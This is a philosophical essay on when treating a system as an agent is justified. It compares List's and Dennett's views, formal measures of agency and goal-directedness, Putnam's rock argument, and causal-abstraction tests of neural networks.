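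Predictive success also isn't evidence for every part of a description. Dennett mentions models in which everyone in a market is perfectly rational and has perfect information. Such a model may predict prices usefully, but nobody concludes that traders know everything. Someone taking the intentional stance starts with a similar idealisation, that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If the robot avoids closed streets all year, that is good evidence that it has information about which streets are closed, but no evidence that it has drawn every conclusion from that information.

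Gładziejewski's work suggests a more limited form of realism. He argues that brains learn by compressing sensory data, and that the resulting models describe how the causes of those data are related to one another, but not what the causes are like in themselves. He therefore calls the view Kantian. His main examples are selves and ordinary objects, but the same could hold for beliefs. A successful ascription would then be evidence that something about the robot is related to barriers, maps and turns in the way a belief would be. Searle could accept this and still deny that the robot understands what a street is.

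## When an agential description is necessary

List's inference from explanatory success to agency is strongest when the agential description is necessary, that is, when nobody could explain the system well without treating it as an agent. But calling a description necessary can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### Four senses of "necessary"

An agential description is *practically necessary* when someone doesn't have time to work out a low-level prediction. A driver who sees the delivery robot reach a barrier can't calculate the states of its transistors, but she can guess that it will look for a way round.

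An agential description is *necessary for a generalisation* if lower-level accounts explain each case but leave out what the cases have in common. It is *necessary for a question* if the question asks for reasons. Someone who asks what a committee member hoped to achieve by voting "yes" won't be satisfied with even a complete account of her neurons. It is *necessary in principle* if no non-agential account would do as well, even for someone with unlimited time, memory and knowledge.

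Dennett remarked that the intentional stance was the only manageable way to predict the best chess computers of 1971, which requires only that the stance be necessary in practice. His later claim that the Martians would miss a real pattern is about a generalisation, as are Putnam's argument about the peg and Fodor's about money. List is a realist about agency, so he needs a sense of necessity that doesn't depend on who is explaining.

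Showing that an agential description is necessary in principle would best support the case for using one, but this is also the hardest kind of necessity to establish. A digital computer always has a complete low-level description, even if it is only a very long list of states, so an agential description could be necessary in principle only if the list is a worse explanation. Even then, failing to find a short non-agential account wouldn't prove that none exists.

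### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

List proposes that we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. He applies this test to a thermostat. We can describe the thermostat as an agent that "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, or we can say that the heating comes on when the temperature is below the target. The mechanical rule is just as short and predicts the same behaviour, so the thermostat fails the test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple, but List's test requires the agential description to be clearly better.

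The chess computer in List's example uses an objective function to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It also fails the test, because List thinks a rule that takes each position to the next explains its play equally well.

However, nobody could write that rule out position by position, since there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible chess positions. To state it briefly, we have to say something like "move to the position that the objective function rates highest". List himself notes in a footnote that if the rule has to refer to the original objective function, one might argue that the redescription hasn't really eliminated the format of a choice.

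However, a system can be described as choosing the best option without having a goal. Physicists can calculate the shape of a hanging chain by comparing possible shapes and finding the one with the lowest centre of gravity, but they don't attribute a goal to the chain. Similarly, a programmer can describe a chess program's objective function as a procedure that adds nine points for a queen and five for a rook. This description keeps the mathematics of choosing the best option without clearly ascribing a desire to win.

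A more serious problem for List's test is that every deterministic system has a rule that takes each state to the next. If human bodies and their surroundings are deterministic, such a rule exists for people too. If its existence were enough to make an agential description dispensable, people would fail the test along with the chess computer. List therefore has to compare descriptions that someone could actually give. His verdict on the chess computer can still be right, because its program is an exact description of manageable length.

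Dennett's player can't run the program in her head, so she needs to assume that the computer is trying to win in order to play against it. An engineer with the code and a second computer doesn't need that assumption. Both claims can be true because they concern different people. Dennett and List disagree about what follows from the player's success. On Dennett's definition it is enough to make the computer an intentional system, but on List's test it isn't enough to make the computer an agent.

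AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a harder case. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of its neural networks plays well even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of this network consists mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network doesn't use an objective function to score possible outcomes as it plays, so a rival description can't refer to one. A program that contains no explicit goal may therefore pass List's test more easily than one that does.

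For the committee member, the agential description is necessary in at least three of the four senses. Nobody can predict her vote from her neurons, her reasons would explain the same vote on a paper ballot, and people who ask why she voted "yes" usually want to know those reasons. List calls ascribing choice-making agency to people "often explanatorily indispensable". He doesn't show that the agential description is necessary in principle, and nobody has a complete non-agential account of a person to compare it with.

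### Who finds the explanation infeasible

List adds that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible", we could say the same about it as about people. But feasibility depends on the explainer's time, computers and access to the system, which is why Nozick's Martians were a problem for Dennett.

Suppose the delivery robot's manufacturer scrambles its code to stop competitors from copying it. The robot behaves exactly as before, but the competitors' engineers can no longer follow the program, so a non-intentional explanation is now infeasible for them, though not for the manufacturer. It would be strange to conclude that scrambling the code made the robot an agent, or made it one only for the competitors.

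List can reply that he treats explanatory necessity only as evidence. Evidence can depend on an observer's situation even when the fact doesn't. A doctor without a scanner may know less about a fracture than a doctor with one, but the bone is broken or intact either way.

But this reply requires some connection between infeasibility and agency. Nobody can predict next month's weather from the motions of air molecules, yet we don't infer that the weather has goals, because treating it as an agent doesn't improve the forecast. The success of an agential description supports an ascription of agency. The infeasibility of other explanations means only that nobody has been able to test them, and one of them may still be better. List's argument is safer if it relies on generalisations about what a system does across many circumstances, because scrambling the code doesn't change those.

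### Questions that ask for a contrast

List also thinks agential explanations suit the "why" questions people ask. He cites the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argued in 2019 that such questions are typically *contrastive*. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. On List's account, agential explanations answer these questions well because they attribute several options to a system and explain why it chose one.

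But a contrastive question often has a good answer that doesn't mention a choice. The car may have failed to stop because dirt covered its camera. The boiler stopped at 21 degrees rather than 22 because its controller stored 21 as the target. Each answer cites something that made the difference between what happened and the alternative, and that something can belong to any level of description.

Some contrastive questions are specifically about reasons. "What was her reason for voting yes rather than no?" has to be answered by describing what she believed and wanted. But "What was the lectern's reason for staying where it was?" has the same form, and every answer to it is false because a lectern has no reasons. So if a description is necessary only because the question is worded as if there were an agent, its necessity can't be evidence that there is one.

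List suggests that the demand for explainable AI gives designers a reason to build systems with stable states that resemble beliefs and goals. Such systems might well be easier to explain as agents. But if their designers also gave them clearly organised programs, the agential description would become more useful but no more necessary.

### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. Bennett thinks Dennett should answer that explanations in terms of thoughts and wants reveal patterns that chemical ones miss. He considers three other answers: that some movements have no chemical explanation, which he says nobody believes today; that we often don't know the chemical explanation; and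 that we need no justification, because we may describe the animal however we like. He thinks Dennett sometimes relies on the second of these and often sounds as though he accepts the third.

Bennett turns this answer into a requirement, the *unity condition*. We may ascribe thoughts and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. He describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing.

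Now suppose that another animal digs when it smells roots, chases when it sees a rabbit and waits beside a hole when it hears scratching. These situations share no single stimulus and the movements are all different, but in each case the animal can do something to get food, and what it does tends to get it. An observer who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if she can't predict which muscles it will use.

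Bennett also allows for mistakes. An animal may dig where there is nothing to eat because the place smells like others where there was food. Its behaviour still fits the pattern, since digging would have brought it food in the situations this one resembles.

The same condition helps an observer decide which belief or desire to ascribe. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It might want the other monkeys to believe that a leopard is near, or it might only want them to climb a tree. To support the more complex ascription, that it wants them to believe something, an observer needs cases in which the cry would lead the others to use the information in some other way instead of climbing a tree.

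Thermostats fail the unity condition because one kind of input produces one kind of output. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but says some things do not meet it at all.

The delivery robot does better. It might learn of a closure from its camera or from a radio bulletin, and respond by turning left, turning right or waiting. The goal of delivering the parcel unites these episodes, but so does the robot's route search, which treats every closure as a change to the same map. Bennett compares thoughts and wants with chemistry and physiology, and he doesn't find it credible that a mechanistic account of that kind would reveal the same unity. A program is a stronger alternative to the agential description because it is already more general than the physics. A system can therefore meet Bennett's condition and still fail List's test.

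### A robot on a grid

This kind of unity can make an agential description shorter. Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, on a 10 by 10 grid with walls between some neighbouring squares. A table that gives its move from every square needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits per square, or 200 bits. Naming one square as its goal takes only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

To work out the moves, an observer needs both the goal and a rule for finding the shortest open route, with a fixed preference when two routes are equally short. If this rule takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, the whole description comes to about 1,007 bits. For a single grid, the table is much shorter.

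If the walls move, however, the observer needs a new table, while the goal and the route-finding rule stay the same. The goal and rule together take about 1,007 bits for any number of wall arrangements. The tables take 1,000 bits for five arrangements and 1,200 for six, so the goal and rule become the shorter description at the sixth. For fifty arrangements, the tables take 10,000 bits. The observer also saves bits if several robots have different goals on one grid, because they can all be described with the same route-finding rule.

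These figures assume that the observer can already see the walls. There are 180 places where a wall could stand, so specifying an arbitrary arrangement takes 180 bits, almost as many as the table. If the description had to include each arrangement, the goal wouldn't become the shorter description until the fifty-first arrangement. An agential description is therefore shorter largely because it can leave out information about the surroundings that the observer already has.

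So far the description includes a goal but doesn't need beliefs. Beliefs become useful if the robot can be wrong. Suppose somebody closes a gap while the robot is on the other side of the grid. The robot keeps heading for the gap until its camera detects the new wall. To predict this, the observer has to track both where the walls are and where they are according to the robot's information.

A programmer could say the same thing by referring to a stored destination and a stored map. This description would be about as short as one that refers to a goal and beliefs, and would make the same predictions. The calculation is therefore a reason to prefer the agential description to the table of moves, but not to the programmer's description.

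List could answer that her description isn't free of goals, because a stored destination that guides the robot in this way is close to a desire as he defines it. His doubt about the chess computer would then apply to the robot too. Someone who thinks, as Searle does, that desires require more than this will regard the program as a genuine alternative. Comparing the lengths of the descriptions can't settle that disagreement.

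### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn a comparison of this kind into a calculation of probability. They define a *device* as something that we describe by what it does in response to each input, and an *agent* as something that we describe by a goal and how well it pursues it. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a set of possible devices, and let *A* be the same average for a set of possible agents. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, then

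P(agent | behaviour) = *A*/(*A* + *D*).

One experiment tested this with a triangle that moves around a simulated grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move using a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the six things that might be in front of it and its four possible last moves. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes one of the best available steps towards it.

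The table gives the negative logarithm of each average probability. A lower number means a better prediction.

| The triangle's behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
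| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is about 6.85, so the agent description is about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable as the device description. The triangle that takes a roundabout route also counts as an agent, because even an inefficient journey to a distant balloon would be unlikely for a simple device.

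The verdicts depend heavily on which agents and devices the observer considers. The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. Agents with fixed goals score 92.1 on the same behaviour, so the triangle would otherwise have counted as a device. The only goals in the experiment were the four balloons, so the observer did not consider an agent that "wants to avoid walls", which they note is a tempting description of the wall-following triangle.

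Another limit is that the calculation compares only two descriptions, so it can favor one even when both fit poorly. In the random case, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but treating all four moves as equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version, in which the devices include every possible computer program and shorter programs count for more. This makes it hard to show that an agential description is necessary in principle. One of those programs combines a particular goal with a planner, which works out the best way to reach any given goal. This program counts as a device, but it does exactly what the agent does. The device description therefore needs to be longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. That length is fixed,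 just as the route-finding rule on the grid took 1,000 bits however often the walls moved.

Orseau and colleagues also suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But if the penalty counts every calculation a device makes and ignores an agent's planning, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complex goals, for instance by counting the length of the goal twice. An observer who chose a different penalty could reach a different verdict. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. List, who cites their work, wants agency to be independent of both.

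### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to argue that a test of agency shouldn't consider only what a system actually does. It also points out that comparing description lengths is of little use for a system with a single yes-or-no decision, since its behaviour is too simple to compress.

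They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left. It should also switch if she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

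To find out what the mouse wants, she breaks the links one at a time. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after each change, which real animals and programs often fail to do.

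An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program usually doesn't.

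Their result can also change with the level of description. In one common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each would bring. A detailed model contains two agents, since the actor aims to follow the critic's ratings and the critic aims to predict accurately. A coarser model of the same program contains only one. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, so the number of agents depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another case, their procedure wrongly treats a human and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent.

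### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They follow Dennett in asking how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, and the score is how much better that prediction is than random guessing.

The first step is to say what a goal predicts without assuming that the system pursues it perfectly. For each level of success, they take the most random way of behaving that achieves it. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, this gives

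*p*_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *u* is how well the action serves the goal on average, and the sum covers all the available actions *d*′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. If there are *n* available actions, the score is the largest value, over all choices of β, of the average of

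ln *p*_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*).

In their example a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the right move with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

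MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid in which wind sometimes blows the player towards a cliff. In the first, they made the player act at random more and more often. Its score for the reward built into the game fell from 2.4 when it acted at random 10% of the time to 0.2 at 50%, and almost to zero at higher rates.

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured players that behaved optimally. The score for the built-in reward was 37.8 with one target square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. According to them, the score fell overall because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the player was trying to reach it. They also used a neural network to search for the reward that best predicted the behaviour. The score for that reward stayed between 32 and 36,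 because the players always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal than the real one.

With one target square, the reward the network found scored 34.3, lower than the built-in reward. The search can miss the best answer, so a low score may mean only that the program failed to find the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if a small difference takes them into different surroundings.

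For List's purposes, the main weakness of the score is that it compares goal-based predictions only with random guessing. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and a thermostat turns on the heating exactly when the room is cold. By the same formula it scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always reaches the cheese. List's test requires the agential description to be clearly better than the best non-agential one, but a simple non-agential rule already predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. A score of this kind can therefore show that a goal predicts behaviour well without showing that an agential description is necessary.

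More recent work differs over whether such a measure could be objective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies mathematically what it means to treat a system as an agent. In earlier work from that programme, an interpretation assigns beliefs to each internal state of a system, and these beliefs must change consistently as new information arrives. The stance remains optional, and a system generally has many such interpretations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that grounding goal-directedness in the intentional stance means giving up on measuring it objectively.

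Two observers who agree on the possible goals, the alternatives and the outcomes to record will calculate the same score for the same behaviour, so the scores aren't arbitrary. But the formulas don't determine which goals and alternatives to consider, so anyone who uses a score as evidence of real agency has to defend those choices separately.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test to help people decide how closely to supervise an AI system. It scores the system on five observable dimensions of behaviour that resembles intentional action. They argue that designers can raise or lower the score through choices about the system's memory, how far ahead it plans and how freely it uses other software. A supervisor can use such a score without deciding whether an agential description is necessary in any of the four senses.

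## Whether beliefs, goals and algorithms can be ascribed to anything

A score for how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour means little if a perfectly fitting goal can be found for any system. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about algorithms, that even a rock might count as running every program. If it does, a critic who calls the delivery robot "only an algorithm" has said nothing specific about the robot, and the programmer's description of the robot is no real alternative to an agential one.

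### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, a simple kind of program with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof and then criticises it.

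Suppose the automaton is a switch that alternates between on and off once a minute. A rock's complete physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ be its states in four successive minutes. If we define "on" as "r₁ or r₃" and "off" as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes from on to off, back to on and then off again, just as the switch does.

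The same four states will also serve for other programs, such as the one that controls a British traffic light.

| Time | Rock's state | Read as a switch | Read as a traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | on | red |
| 12:01 | r₂ | off | red and amber |
| 12:02 | r₃ | on | green |
| 12:03 | r₄ | off | amber |

Putnam's example covers seven minutes, but the method works for a run of any length. He concluded that having a mind can't consist in running the right program, because rocks would then have minds.

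In 1990 John Searle made a similar claim, that someone could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar. In *Relativity of Computational Descriptions*, Jablonski takes the idea to be that a large object contains so many particles, in so many changing relations, that an observer could always label some of them to match the steps of a given program. He contrasts this with a more cautious example from the philosopher William Lycan, in which the water molecules in a bucket might match a program by chance.

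### States that never occurred

One could object that "r₁ or r₃" isn't a genuine kind of physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such combinations.

Chalmers objects that running a program depends on what a system would do, as well as on what it does. If a real timed switch is on, it will go off a minute later, however it came to be on. This isn't guaranteed for Putnam's rock. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that the definition of "off" doesn't cover. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he relied on information about its surroundings during that next minute, which Chalmers considers illegitimate.

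A program also has rules for states it doesn't reach on a given run. Suppose the traffic light can also flash amber, and that flashing amber leads to red. None of the rock's four states stands for flashing amber, so the mapping doesn't specify what would follow it. Putnam has matched the rock only to a *trace*, the series of states a program goes through on one run.

Chalmers then shows that many ordinary objects can meet both requirements if the program takes no input. The object needs a clock, which is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is a part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it. The clock's states stand for the run that actually occurs when the dial is at 1 and for a run that starts from flashing amber when it is at 2, and further positions cover any remaining states. Chalmers concludes that programs without inputs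 are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only go through a fixed series of states.

Programs that take inputs are harder to ascribe to an arbitrary object, because the same state must lead to different results depending on the input. Pressing a pedestrian's button changes what a traffic light does next, for example, but has no effect on a clock. An object could get round this by recording every input, since each series of inputs would leave it in a different state, which an observer could label with the state the program would have reached. Chalmers accepts that this works for any object that also has a dial and gives the right outputs, and he finds the result troubling. Suppose one program outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By this standard, a machine that runs the first program also runs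 the second, as long as it has a dial and records its inputs.

Chalmers therefore uses a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state has several components, like the delivery robot's three memory cells. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur. If the program takes 110 to 111, putting the three physical cells into 110 by hand must lead to 111.

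A fake could still meet Chalmers's definition if each component recorded the previous values of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start, which is too long to fit in the universe. Chalmers would still like a definition that excludes such fakes, and he acknowledges that his own may also exclude real computers, because they often move a stored item from one part of memory to another.

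Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the trace of a program's run. This would matter if a mental state depended only on what happens while someone is in it, which may be true of conscious experience. In 1989 Tim Maudlin questioned whether disconnecting an idle part of a system could change what the system was experiencing. Belief, by contrast, seems to depend partly on what a system would do in other circumstances. If the delivery robot believes that Bridge Street is closed, it would look for another route even if Station Road were closed too. A rock that matches one trace of the robot's program has no such tendency, so on this view it lacks the belief.

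Even if the rock is excluded, a system can still run more than one program. Chalmers accepts that most systems run several automata at once, but points out that this is harmless unless every system runs all of them. Shagrir, who defends Marr's levels, thinks such cases undermine the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

Jablonski uses Marr's example of a housefly, which lands when the image of a surface expands fast enough, to raise a related difficulty. A coarse program might treat the image as a single item, while a finer one treats it as a grid of black and white pixels and compares each grid with enlarged copies of the last. Two robot flies could run the same program on the coarse description and different programs on the finer one, and Jablonski sees no reason to privilege either description. This is a problem for anyone who identifies beliefs with program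 states, because they have to say which level of detail matters. Algorithmic descriptions still have content, though, since at either level some systems fit a given program and others don't.

### Swapping states in a neural network

Researchers studying how a neural network solves a task use a test that resembles Chalmers's requirement. They propose an algorithm, change one of its variables, change the matching part of the network's internal state, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree under all such changes, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

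Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined this test with a task about matching pairs. A network receives four items. It should answer "yes" if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does, and "no" if only one of them does. The obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. With colours as the items, a researcher could test it like this:

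1. She gives the algorithm red, red, blue, green. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no".
2. She changes the algorithm's record of the left pair to "different". Now neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes".
3. She gives the network an input in which the left pair really is different, and copies the part of its internal state that supposedly records this.
4. She runs the network on red, red, blue, green, inserts the copied part and lets the network finish. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the answer should change to "yes".

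The score is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Finding the right part to copy is difficult because the network's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and any record of the left pair may involve all of them. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which converts the list into another of the same length in which a few entries are supposed to carry the record. They swap those entries and convert the list back. Most researchers use linear maps, in which each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones.

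*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching changes doesn't by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter condition, *constructive* abstraction, requires each of those variables to have its own block of the network's variables, much as Chalmers assigns each component its own region.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

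Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers put no limit on the alignment map, some map will always pass the test. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for pieces of text.
- Different inputs never produce the same internal state at any layer, so no information about the input disappears.
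- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof concerns swaps of values that actual inputs could produce. Roughly, the whole input can be recovered from each internal state, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from that state. After a swap, the map can convert the mixed list into whichever internal state makes the network give the algorithm's answer. As with Putnam's rock, the match with the algorithm comes mostly from the mapping.

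Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units, to do the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the score for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, so the record of each pair seemed easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear map, which was itself a neural network, the score was close to perfect in every layer. Even untrained networks with random settings scored over 80% with the most flexible map. However, an algorithm that began by copying the first item stayed at about 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was not powerful enough.

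They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover these results. They are also stronger evidence against the unrestricted test, because an untrained model can't do the task and so isn't using any algorithm to do it.

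When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored low, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. They therefore think a good map should generalise beyond its training data. But the maps had already generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so new examples are a useful check only if they differ enough from the training examples.

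Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to do so. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability did. This made Sutter and colleagues inclined to trust these maps, though they couldn't justify this formally.

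*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates these results to Putnam's and Searle's arguments and discusses whether maps should be linear. It reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way.

Linear maps can also mislead, according to *Parasite Features* (2026), because they can combine causally unrelated features that together imitate the proposed variable. Simple rotations failed on some tasks, but more flexible maps made spurious results more likely, such as a subject's gender appearing to control whether a verb is singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) further restricts linear maps by limiting how much they can magnify their input.

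### A goal for every system

Goals and beliefs can be just as easy to ascribe. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by how likely it would be to take each action after any series of inputs. An observer then imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes sends a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. If no other behaviour would be more likely to earn at least one success signal there, the observer may treat the imagined environment as what the system believes and wants. This environment needn't resemble the system's real surroundings.

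An observer can interpret any system, even a rock, as behaving optimally, for example by imagining an environment in which the system is certain to succeed whatever it does.

An observer might also require an environment in which the system's actual behaviour is the only optimal one, so that anyone who knew the goal could work out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the system behaves deterministically. The observer can then imagine an environment in which a single departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently rules out success. For example, she can explain why Dennett's lectern stays where it is by ascribing to it the belief that any movement would make its goal permanently unreachable.

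A system that acts at random can't meet this requirement. Suppose a robot turns left half the time and right half the time, and succeeds with probability *p* if it turns left and *q* if it turns right. Its overall chance of success is (*p* + *q*)/2. This is the best available only if *p* = *q*, and in that case always turning left is just as good.

The result can change if the observer compares a system only with others that share its limitations. Suppose a robot with no memory comes to two junctions that look identical, and has to go straight on at the first and turn at the second. It fails if it always turns or always goes straight on. If it turns with probability *t* at each junction, it succeeds with probability *t*(1 − *t*), which is highest, at 1/4, when *t* is 1/2. Random turning is therefore the only optimal behaviour for a robot without memory. *Formalising the intentional stance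 2* uses a similar puzzle, about an absent-minded driver, to make this point.

McGregor and colleagues call their result on deterministic systems a kind of "no-go theorem". It implies that agents among these systems don't behave in a special way that an observer could test for. Orseau and colleagues tried to test for agents by comparing them with devices. That comparison can still be informative, but only because the observer has already excluded contrived goals such as the lectern's. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank interpretations, and they expect contrived ones will rarely help to explain anything.

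### Beliefs that change with the evidence

Earlier work on "as-if" agency required ascribed beliefs to change consistently with new information, which is one way to narrow the choice of interpretation. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system has an optimal interpretation, it always has later interpretations that follow from it, but the rule for updating is unusual.

Suppose a robot needs to succeed at least once but can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case only action A would bring another success, and a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case it needs action B. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, whereas choosing A leaves a 10% chance of none. The robot therefore chooses B, as if it were sure that it hadn't succeeded. The observer can account for this by updating the beliefs ascribed to the robot on the assumption that no success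 has occurred, even if one has.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent tries to collect rewards in an environment it can't fully see. In their account, an interpretation assigns each of the system's internal states a set of probabilities about the environment. When an input moves the system into a new state, the new probabilities must follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence. The system's action in each state must also be the best one given the probabilities assigned to that state.

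One example is a machine based on a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which an observer interprets as the probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. The machine performs action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

Suppose the machine starts at *m* = 0, so on this reading it is sure that the variable is 2. It performs action 1, which, according to the model the observer ascribes to it, leaves the variable equally likely to be 1 or 2. It then receives an input that has a probability of 1/5 if the variable is now 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the variable is 1 should become

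(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25.

When the machine receives this input, its own rule takes it from 0 to 0.25. It then performs action 2, which is the best action for that belief.

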